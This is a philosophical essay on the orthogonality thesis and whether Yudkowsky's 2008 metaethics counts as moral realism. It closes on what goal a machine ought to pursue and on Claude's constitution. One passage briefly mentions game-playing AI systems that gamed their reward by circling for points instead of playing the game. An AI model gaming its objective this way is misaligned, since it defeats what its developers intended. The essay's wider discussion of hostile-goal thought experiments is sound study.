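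Bostrom describes three ways for orthogonality to be true even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire the beliefs, and so not discover the moral truths in the relevant sense. Or it might work so differently from us that it had nothing we could call beliefs or desires, so a claim about what moral beliefs do would not apply to it.

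*The domain of orthogonality*, a post on GreaterWrong, takes the opposite view, arguing that moral truths, if they motivate by themselves, would rule out a large part of Bostrom's plane of goals and intelligence. That would follow if a mind could not become very good at planning without also fully comprehending those truths. Bostrom needs only the possibility that a mind could have the first ability without the second. He hasn't proved that any mind does, but his opponents would have to prove it impossible.

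Dung grants a strong internalism, without Smith's exception for irrational minds, which makes his own case harder to argue. He then points out that this internalism is only a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. It implies that a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned us all into paperclips would not have been sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting."

Dung's reply shifts the doubt from the third premise to the second. If moral judgements motivate by definition, a machine that isn't motivated hasn't made any, so we can no longer assume that intelligence alone would lead it to discover moral truths in that sense. The case of the amoralist raised the same difficulty. But the reply doesn't work against Pearce, because he thinks agony itself motivates whoever feels it, however we define a judgement.

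### Whether such a mind could exist

Armstrong leaves moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about what it means and no experiment can settle the matter. He asks instead which goals we could put into an artificial agent. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for some goals that concern the agent's own intelligence and for goals too complicated for the agent to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

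He then lists what someone who denies this must believe. If she thinks no highly intelligent agent could have some goal *G*, she must also think that no efficient agent with that goal could exist in the real world. On her view, a being with unlimited intelligence and resources that shared the goal could not design such an agent. A human society could not build one even with a million years to work on it, however much it wanted to, and no process of evolution or training could produce one.

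A realist might say that a good society would refuse to try to design the agent. Armstrong answers this in a footnote. Suppose a truthful and powerful being offers the society great rewards if it designs the agent, threatens to destroy everyone if it fails, and promises that nobody will ever run the program. Even good people would then have a strong reason to try their best, so Armstrong's opponent has to say that they would fail anyway.

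As Armstrong says, most of these claims follow from the first, so a realist who accepts the first does not weaken her position by accepting the others. But they show that she has to claim that nobody could make an efficient agent that pursued *G*, which is a stronger claim than that wise beings would choose not to pursue it.

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument against Pearce explains why this is hard to believe. Suppose a machine can work out that one plan would produce a billion paperclips and hurt nobody, while another would produce a trillion and poison a city. The machine already has the difficult knowledge. To turn it into a paperclip maximizer, we need only connect it to a device that carries out whichever plan produces more paperclips, and comparing two numbers takes hardly any intelligence.

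A realist could answer that a machine able to foresee the poisoning would also see that it was wrong and refuse to report the second number. Some machines might, but she has to claim that every possible machine able to do the calculation would refuse, including one that only calculates. This is a version of the constructive argument about minds, and it is harder to dismiss as interference than the little grey man, because the device uses correct predictions to choose an action, as any planner must, and does not stop a convinced mind from acting on its conclusion.

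These arguments are not a proof, because foreseeing what a whole city will do may require a kind of understanding that always changes what a mind wants. But nobody has explained why understanding would have this effect without assuming that the mind already has feelings or concerns like ours.

### What the 2008 position adds

None of these defences depends on Yudkowsky's account of "right", so the orthogonality thesis would be no less plausible if that account were completely wrong. Armstrong sets realism aside, and Dung grants it for the sake of argument. An error theorist can say that there are no moral truths for the machine to discover. Brink can say that the machine might discover moral truths and be indifferent to them.

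The 2008 position can't refute the realist by itself either. It implies that some minds could know what is right and not care, which she denies, so using it as a premise against her would beg the question. The case for orthogonality supports the position more than the reverse. The example of the two plans gives us an independent reason to think that a powerful mind could be unmoved by morality, and this is evidence for any theory that allows such minds, including Yudkowsky's.

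His position does help explain why the realist's third premise seems so natural. In the exchange with Pearce, he said that when we think about happiness, our thoughts include our brain's instruction to pursue it, and we mistake this pull for a property of happiness. When we imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, we give that mind the same instruction without noticing, so we imagine that it wants to be happy. Yudkowsky says he once made this mistake himself and recognized it in 2003. If he is right, we would find the premise plausible even if it were false. That doesn't show that the premise is false, since Pearce can reply that we feel the pull because it really is a property of happiness.

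Yudkowsky's position also lets him criticize the maximizer's makers on moral grounds. He can say that a universe of happy people is better than a universe of paperclips, and that this is true even though the maximizer doesn't care. He can therefore object to Pearce's premise without giving up the belief that happiness matters. An error theorist can tell the makers that she doesn't want to become paperclips, but not that they are doing wrong. An externalist realist can say everything Yudkowsky says, and can add that the maximizer has a reason to stop.

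### Possible minds and likely ones

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for defending the claim that a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist, then treating it as evidence that someone is likely to build one. The post calls this a "switcheroo" that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. That is a fair complaint about any argument that goes straight from orthogonality to disaster, because the possibility of such an AI is very weak evidence that anyone will build it.

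Armstrong says a particular team will build the first real AIs, using particular methods and with particular goals in mind, so it will probably choose from a narrow part of the space of possible goals. He thinks the orthogonality thesis matters to the designers mainly as a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

We need evidence about training to say more. Dung notes that developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to maximize a reward the developers define. This method can produce systems skilled at pursuing many different rewards, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems became very good at collecting points endlessly by moving in circles instead of playing the game, so greater skill did not bring them a better goal.

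These examples come from narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether the same variety of rewards could produce a machine able to do almost anything. Some rewards may be too simple or too rare to teach such wide abilities. A system's final goal is also harder to identify if developers trained it in some other way. Petersen's and Railton's arguments are more plausible here than as claims about every possible mind. Machines that have to learn complicated goals from people might usually pick up some human concerns.

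If so, that would be very good news, but it would not support the realist objection. The machines would be kind because of how people had trained them, much as most dogs are friendly to people because people bred them to be, not because the dogs worked out that it was right. The same training might have worked just as well if there were no moral truths to discover.

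## How much the position concedes to moral realism

A moral realist who no longer expects every superintelligence to be good may still want to know whether Yudkowsky believes in morality as she understands it. Yudkowsky called his metaethics "real and objective, just not universal", while LessWrong's entry on metaethics describes him as loosely a cognitivist but not a realist. Both descriptions are defensible because people use "realist" and "objective" in several ways.

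The 2008 position is a form of minimal realism. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defined realism about any subject in a similarly undemanding way in 1988. The LessWrong entry withholds the label because Yudkowsky thinks moral claims are about logical facts, not facts about the world. By that reasoning, a mathematician who believes there is no largest prime would not be a realist about arithmetic, a conclusion she might reject. The entry gives a better reason when it adds that, on his view, some possible minds would not find moral truths compelling.

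"Objective" can mean at least three things: that a claim is true whatever anyone believes about it, that it stays true when our desires change, or that it has the same force for everyone, human or not. Yudkowsky claims the first two for morality but gives up the third, which is what he means by "not universal". He is also a little cautious about the word "real", saying that fixed computations are "at least halfway real".

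In the comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a 2010 post, Yudkowsky explained why he preferred the label "cognitivism" to "realism". He believes that moral questions have true answers, which may be all that "realism" means. But the word may also suggest that there is some ineffable stuff that compels every agent to obey it and could make murder right if its state were different.

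The post defined strong moral realism as the view that nearly every being with enough computing power and scientific knowledge would agree about how the universe ought to be and help make it that way. It argued that Yudkowsky's weaker view leads us to expect just what an anti-realist expects. If goodness is a long list of criteria, we have no reason to think aliens have found the same list, and an alien that learned how we came by ours would not switch to it. We also don't look for the shortest list, though scientists prefer simpler theories. Yudkowsky replied that simplicity is a guide to the causes of physical events, not to the axioms of a subject like arithmetic.

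His answer preserves the truth of moral claims, but the comparison with arithmetic has another weakness. Aliens that count will sooner or later notice the primes, because some collections of things cannot be split into equal groups of two or more. They would have no reason to single out the computation behind "right" unless they met us or something like us. One participant in the 2010 discussion said you have to search a very narrow region of the possible computations to find that one, and asked what makes it so special.

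### The paperclip maximizer's speech

Manon de Gaillande had raised a similar difficulty two years earlier. Yudkowsky had ended a short restatement of his theory by telling readers to look at the living child, safely off the tracks, and ask what could be more important, rather than seek their justification in some surprising twist of logic. De Gaillande replied that the same speech would work for any goal. We could tell a paperclip maximizer that "good" means "maximizes paperclips", that further thought could only lead it into a mistake, and that it needn't care if other minds prefer to rescue children. The maximizer would find this as reassuring as we find Yudkowsky's version.

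De Gaillande had a personal reason for asking. The commenter didn't care about some things that most people care about, but tried to act like someone who held the usual morals, and had hoped for an argument that would make those morals convincing.

To see how far the symmetry goes, let "c-right" mean "leading to the most paperclips", and let "c-better" be the matching word for "better".

| What a human can truly say | What the maximizer can truly say |
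|---|---|
| Saving the child is right, whatever anybody wants | Melting down the rails is c-right, whatever anybody wants |
| A pill that made me like murder would not make murder right | A pill that made me like pencils would not make pencils c-right |
| Humans are better than paperclip maximizers | Paperclip maximizers are c-better than humans |

Each side can agree with everything in the other's column. Yudkowsky accepted this in a post later that August, where he compared us with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about making heaps of prime size, but he denied that it makes human morality arbitrary. We call a choice arbitrary when we expect a justification and don't find one, and we need some standard to recognise a justification. By our standard, sorting pebbles is arbitrary and saving lives is not. The Pebblesorters use a different word, "p-arbitrary", and by their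 standard music and laughter have no point. Yudkowsky grants that human morality is p-arbitrary. He says that he takes the human side "not because it is the human one, but because it is right", and insists that he means this sincerely.

In his post No License To Be Human, Yudkowsky warns against reading him as saying that we should save children because humans happen to value them. In the 2010 discussion he said that the way human brains work is part of what causes us to save a baby, but not part of what makes saving the baby right. Similarly, a chemist may believe that hydrogen is lighter than oxygen because her teacher told her so, but the teacher's word doesn't make it lighter. If human nature were what made actions right, Yudkowsky says, he would have to agree with the relativist that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them.

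Whether this answers de Gaillande depends on what the objection is. If it is that we have no good reason to prefer the child to the paperclips, Yudkowsky has a fair answer, since the child's life is a reason, and anyone who demands a further reason will need some standard for judging it. But the objection might instead be that our standard is superior to the maximizer's only when judged by our own standard. In that case his reply just repeats that judgment. "Right", "better" and "arbitrary" all take their meaning from the standard in question, so it isn't surprising that judgments made in those terms favour it. Yudkowsky would say that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge it.

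A paperclip maximizer could also tell a robust realist that paperclips are what really matter, independently of anyone's attitudes. The realist would reply that this is false. On her view, the human and the maximizer are making incompatible claims, so at most one of them can be right. On Yudkowsky's view, both may be right, because they mean different things by "matter".

Yudkowsky's reply is least useful to people in de Gaillande's position. If their idealised values include what other people care about, some argument would turn their pretence into conviction, but Yudkowsky hasn't supplied it. If their idealised values leave out what other people care about, pointing at the child won't help.

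Some readers looked for a difference between the two columns that doesn't depend on taking a side. Roko proposed values that any agent must pursue as a means to whatever else it wants. Another reader replied that these hold only for some goals in some circumstances. Staying alive, for example, is no use to an agent that only wants to be switched off. Even if every agent did need knowledge and steel, so that the human and the maximizer both wanted steel, we still wouldn't know which of them should have it.

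In a later discussion of the Pebblesorters, a reader suggested that human morality approximates mathematical truths about well-being and cooperation, as human counting approximates truths about numbers. On this view, the Pebblesorters are not doing morality, just as a creature that recites "one, two, seventeen, six" while watching sheep go by is not counting. Our standard does have something special about it, since cooperation helps agents with many different goals. But the maximizer can learn the same mathematics and use it to work out when it no longer needs to cooperate.

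### The charge of relativism

Roko said he would call a view moral relativism if it stays the same when we swap our values for the Pebblesorters'. In the comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a participant said that the general public would call it that too. Yudkowsky agreed that a theory which justified acts by referring to particular agents would be relativist, but denied that his did. He said that ordinary people think it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water-gourd, and start talking about transcendent stuff only after a good deal of bad philosophy. When the participant asked why we should follow our preferences and not those of the Babyeaters, aliens that eat their own children, Yudkowsky didn't mention humans in his answer and said that children shouldn't die but should live and have fun.

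The charge of relativism covers two different views. An agent relativist thinks that an act is right if it fits the standard of whoever does it, so the maximizer does nothing wrong when it kills us. Yudkowsky clearly rejects this. A speaker relativist thinks that whether "Killing is wrong" is true depends on the standard of whoever says it. If each speaker's idealised values determine what "right" refers to, as in Chappell's reconstruction, Yudkowsky's theory implies this whenever two speakers' standards differ. The claim doesn't mention the speaker, but which claim the sentence makes depends on who says it. The 2008 position is therefore a kind of speaker relativism, though an unusual one, because each speaker's standard also applies to imaginary situations in which the speaker wants something else.

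Yudkowsky could resist being classified as a relativist by saying that "right" refers to the same computation no matter who says it, and that a creature with a different standard is using a different word. One participant in the debate thought this was largely a matter of definition. Yudkowsky says "morality" where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have".

How to translate other creatures' moral words is hard to settle, because we translate some words by what they refer to and others by the part they play in people's lives. A Japanese meal of fish and rice is breakfast if people eat it when they get up, but it isn't porridge. Yudkowsky treats "right" like "porridge", as a word to translate by what it refers to. He said that a translation program makes a mistake if it renders the Babyeaters' word as "morality", because they are talking about a different subject.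 His critics treat "right" like "breakfast". Another participant parodied his view by saying that Spaniards who seem to disagree with us about ethics are really discussing "familydutyhonoring".

Yudkowsky can answer the parody, because Spaniards share enough of our standard for either method to translate their word as "ethics". The Babyeaters are a real problem, since they use their word to guide choices, praise and blame much as we use ours. But translating it as "right" wouldn't show that a standard exists above both species. We would still have to decide whether one species was correct, both were correct by their own standards, or neither was.

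The participant who said that the public would call the theory relativist largely agreed with it, but warned that it was open to a charge of chauvinism. If humans may override the Babyeaters because of what humans prefer, then presumably one human culture may override another. The 2008 position doesn't imply this. Whether to impose our values on our neighbours is itself a moral question, and by a standard that includes people's control over their own lives, doing so will often be wrong. Another reader worried that without a neutral morality, the stronger side will win conflicts between species. That may be true, but a robust realist would also need force against a maximizer that moral arguments don't move.

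### Fixed standards and binding ones

The relativism charge persists because people expect morality to have authority over everyone, as well as fixed answers. They expect an agent who ignores morality to be at fault in its own decisions, whatever it wants. In 2011, after reading Chappell's reconstruction, Luke Muehlhauser suspected that making moral words into rigid designators was a kind of trick, though perhaps not a deliberate one, because the words could easily keep their absolutist connotations in a theory where these no longer apply. He still thought Yudkowsky might be right, and he wanted the matter settled because the design of Friendly AI could depend on it.

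A standard can be fixed without having authority, as calendars show. The year 1900 was a leap year in the Julian calendar, which has one every fourth year, but not in the Gregorian, which skips three of these every four centuries. Neither fact depends on what anyone wants, so a pill that changed our desires would change neither. But someone who keeps the Julian calendar isn't making a mistake about the Gregorian one. Although rigid designation can give Yudkowsky a standard that is fixed in this way, it gives the maximizer no reason to follow that standard. Muehlhauser was right to worry that listeners will take Yudkowsky to be claiming more than this, though Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he did say "not universal".

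The error theorists J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce think that authority is part of what moral words mean. On their view, if I tell a torturer that he must stop, I am claiming that he has a reason to stop regardless of what he wants. They think nobody has reasons of this kind, and conclude that all such claims are false. Joyce compares "wrong" with the Polynesian word *tapu*. To call a thing *tapu* is to say, roughly, that it carries an invisible pollution. Those of us who don't believe in the pollution say that nothing is *tapu*, not that the word must refer to whatever the islanders avoided.

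Yudkowsky is closer to Mackie and Joyce than he sounds. He writes that we easily come to think of goodness as detachable from every criterion, and that this conception is incoherent. He admits that he once hoped for a perfectly abstract argument. So he agrees that ordinary moral thought contains a mistake, but doesn't think the mistake makes moral claims false. We kept the word "atom" after physicists split what we had thought was indivisible, but when we stopped believing in magic, we concluded that there had never been any witches. Yudkowsky is right if morality can do without its supposed authority, as atoms could do without indivisibility. Joyce is right if that authority is as essential to morality as magic was to witches. People's reactions give each view a little support. Most of us would still call torture wrong if we gave up the idea of universal authority, but many of us, like de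 Gaillande, would feel that we had lost something we had been promised.

David Enoch, a robust realist, has argued that we can't do without this authority because we assume it whenever we deliberate. Someone wondering whether to leave her job assumes that there is an answer and that she could get it wrong. The 2008 position can supply such an answer, since her idealised values may favour leaving even if she decides to stay. Enoch would reply that she is asking what she really has reason to do, not what her own standard recommends. A defender of Yudkowsky can agree that she isn't thinking about her standard, and add that she is thinking about her colleagues, her children and the rent.

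A 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum reached the same disagreement. A philosopher said that the most important disagreements are about which standards are really warranted, and his opponent asked, "Really warranted by what?" The philosopher had earlier raised a relevant puzzle about induction. Call an emerald "grue" if somebody first observes it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds we have seen are both green and grue, yet it is reasonable to expect later ones to be green. The philosopher thought this expectation would have been reasonable even if the later ones turned out to be blue. If so, it isn't reasonable merely because it succeeds, and we seem to accept at least one standard whose authority doesn't depend on what we want.

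This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that binding standards are too mysterious to exist. His opponent replied that belief by its nature aims at accuracy, whereas morality has no such built-in aim. But someone who expects green emeralds and someone who expects grue ones both aim at accuracy, so that aim alone doesn't favour either expectation. Still, the puzzle supports the authority of morality only indirectly. A maximizer that expects green emeralds fully meets the standard for belief, and we would still need to show that it violates another standard by killing us.

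### Authority that nobody can feel

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks us to imagine that the true morality requires us to make as much helium as possible. We understand the proof of this and everything else there is to understand, but we still see nothing good about helium. Some morally sensitive aliens watch in horror as we spend our time on love and games instead. A robust realist who is also an externalist has to admit that this is possible. Carlsmith calls this alienation, meaning that what you should do may not appeal to you however well you understand it.

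The example makes universal authority look less attractive. If people saw no appeal in helium even after learning all there is to know, it is unclear what its authority over them would amount to. Another contributor to the 2025 debate imagined a god who commands everyone to dance the Macarena each Tuesday but does nothing to those who refuse, and thought we would have no reason to obey. But one reader of Carlsmith's essay, an externalist realist, said that he would regard his indifference to helium as a fault in himself and try to correct it.

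Internalist realists rule out the possibility that you should maximize helium despite having no reason to care about it, because they think anyone who fully understood what was good would come to care about it. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing kind of realism, but he can't see how facts could change the motives of every mind that understood them. He compares it with an anti-realist view, on which what you should do depends on what you would care about if you understood everything. This view also rules out obligations that you wouldn't care about even with full understanding. Its drawback is that an ideally informed paperclip maximizer should apparently make paperclips.

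On the 2008 position, the paperclip maximizer shouldn't, in our sense of the word, make paperclips out of people, though it can truly say "I should" in its own language. Carlsmith knows this argument but thinks a certain realist hope is lost anyway, because we can show the maximizer to be mistaken only from our own point of view. In his own life, though, he cares less about the distinction between realism and anti-realism than about whether he could become alienated from what he ought to do. The 2008 position protects him from that as long as his word "right" refers to his own idealised values.

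Yudkowsky can't easily keep this advantage and also give everybody the same standard. If "right" refers to each person's own idealised values, nobody can be wholly alienated from it, but two people's standards may differ. If it refers to values that humans in general would share, everybody who uses the word is talking about the same thing, but someone with unusual values, as de Gaillande may be, could understand the standard perfectly and remain unmoved by it.

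Giving up universal authority also helps Yudkowsky answer an evolutionary objection to realism. Sharon Street has argued that natural selection gave us the moral attitudes that helped our ancestors to have children. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be remarkable luck for the two to match. A realist can reply that our ancestors did better by perceiving moral truths, but that is a worse explanation than the simpler one that people who loved their children left more descendants. Yudkowsky needs no luck, because the attitudes that evolution gave us help to determine what "right" refers to. He says the existence of creatures built to do right is perhaps a moral miracle, but not a causal one. The drawback, as Chappell pointed out, is that his view lets us know our own deepest values are right without investigating whether they are.

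### Four views compared

The table compares the 2008 position with its main rivals. Relativism here means the view that each person or society has its own moral standard, which changes when their values do.

| | 2008 position | Robust realism | Relativism | Error theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are some moral claims true? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by somebody's standard | No |
| Could everyone be mistaken? | Yes, about what is right, but nobody's idealised values fail by that person's own standard | Yes, perhaps even after ideal reflection | Yes, about what a standard implies, but not about the standard itself | Everyone who thinks that anything is right or wrong is mistaken |
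| Would a change of desires change what is right? | No | No | Yes, if it changed the standard | No, because nothing is right |
| Is the paperclip maximizer making an error? | No, though it is doing wrong | Yes, if it thinks our deaths don't count | Not by its own standard | Only if it has moral beliefs |
| Has it a reason to stop? | Only by our standard | Yes, whatever it wants | Only if its own standard provides one | No moral reason |

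Yudkowsky and the robust realist can both make exceptions in the third row for matters of taste, such as ice cream.

Yudkowsky and the robust realist disagree most clearly in the last two rows. Yudkowsky can say that the maximizer should stop, and even that the people it is about to kill are a reason for it to stop, because "reason", like "should", can refer to our standard. The realist means that the maximizer makes a mistake in its own deliberation by giving those people no weight, whereas Yudkowsky thinks its deliberation may contain no flaw.

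Yudkowsky therefore agrees with realists that there are moral facts, that our wishes don't alter them, and that whole societies can be wrong about them. He denies that these facts bind or move every intelligence. Some realists, who care mainly about whether moral facts bind every intelligence, can agree with him that the maximizer will feel nothing when it learns that murder is wrong, and still think he has left out the most important thing about morality.

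Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts against moral realism on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term only for views that would make a difference to how people live. He counts two. The first is that there are reasons for action which we can't explain in any other terms and which apply to us regardless of what we want. Yudkowsky's 2008 position includes no such claim. The second is that there is a single compelling account of what is good for others. Gloor would accept this if all philosophically inclined people, reflecting under ideal conditions, thought the question precise enough to answer and gave largely the same detailed answer.

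Yudkowsky hopes for agreement like this among humans, but his theory doesn't guarantee it. So by Gloor's test, whether Yudkowsky's account of morality counts as realism depends partly on human psychology. The maximizer's indifference wouldn't count against it, because Gloor requires the answer to compel only those who want to do good for others. Another view is that value depends on what each person would want with full information. Gloor classes this view as a form of subjectivism and, for his purposes, as anti-realist, though he admits that this isn't the only reasonable way to draw the line.

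### What one would have a machine aim at

Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. An error theorist who cares as much as Yudkowsky does about children's lives could help him write a program to protect them, though she wouldn't call its results "right". They could also disagree about whether the Babyeaters have a morality, and this wouldn't change the program.

A programmer who is a robust realist may want a machine to pursue the moral truth even if that truth were that we should produce helium, and no human being could see the point of it after any amount of reflection. A programmer who held the 2008 position would consider such a machine a catastrophe, because "right" refers to things like a child's life and not to helium.

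One contributor to the 2025 debate rejects moral realism but took seriously a wager in its favour. The wager is that we lose nothing by acting as if realism is true, because if it is false, nothing has any value. The young Yudkowsky used almost the same argument to justify building a superintelligence. On his 2008 position, the argument fails because it still matters whether a child lives even if there are no robust moral truths.

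We can work out how much difference this makes. Suppose we must choose between a machine that pursues robust moral truth and one that serves idealised human values. Let *p* be the probability that there are robust moral truths, and let *r* be the share of what they require that the second machine would achieve anyway. Count the best possible outcome as 1, and assume that the first machine achieves nothing if there is no robust truth for it to find. The expected values are then

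truth-seeking machine: *p*

human-values machine: *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*).

The truth-seeking machine is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If the two kinds of value have nothing in common, so that *r* is 0, we need to be more than 50% confident in robust realism. If *r* is 0.5, we need to be more than about 67% confident, and if it is 0.9, more than about 91%. The wager leaves out the term (1 − *p*), and without it the truth-seeking machine is the better choice whenever *r* is less than 1, however unlikely robust realism is.

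These figures depend on measuring robust value and human value on one scale, which is doubtful. Someone certain of the 2008 position would also give no weight to robust truths that did not motivate us. But the calculation suggests that a programmer who is merely unsure about realism should usually choose human values. She may not lose much by doing so. If people would want to follow robust moral truths once they learned of them, a machine serving their idealised values would follow those truths too. It would differ from a machine built to follow robust truths only in cases like helium, where people would not want to follow the truth even after learning of it.

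People who train AI models now have to word their aims without settling these questions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document that describes the values the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have, and that helps shape the model in training. The blogger thezvi credits the document mainly to the philosopher Amanda Askell and to Carlsmith in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi quotes its central aspiration, that Claude should be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". The drafters hope that Claude, like most good people, can be ethical without first resolving hard philosophical questions.

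Yudkowsky and a robust realist could both endorse that aspiration, each understanding "good" in their own way. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it has learned from human writing. On the 2008 position, this would make the human standard the natural target. A robust realist would hope that the same concepts lead beyond that standard. thezvi thinks the theory will matter more as machines face situations for which our moral intuitions are badly suited. The two readings are also most likely to diverge in those situations.

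*‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) introduced readers of the Washington Free Beacon to the ethicists shaping Claude's conscience. Somebody who says that morality isn't objective may mean that moral claims are never true, that they are true only for a particular culture, or that they are true but don't bind a paperclip maximizer, so the headline doesn't show that these ethicists think anything goes. Yudkowsky holds the third view and still calls his morality objective. To find out what such a person would have a machine do, it would be more useful to ask about the helium than to ask whether morality is objective.
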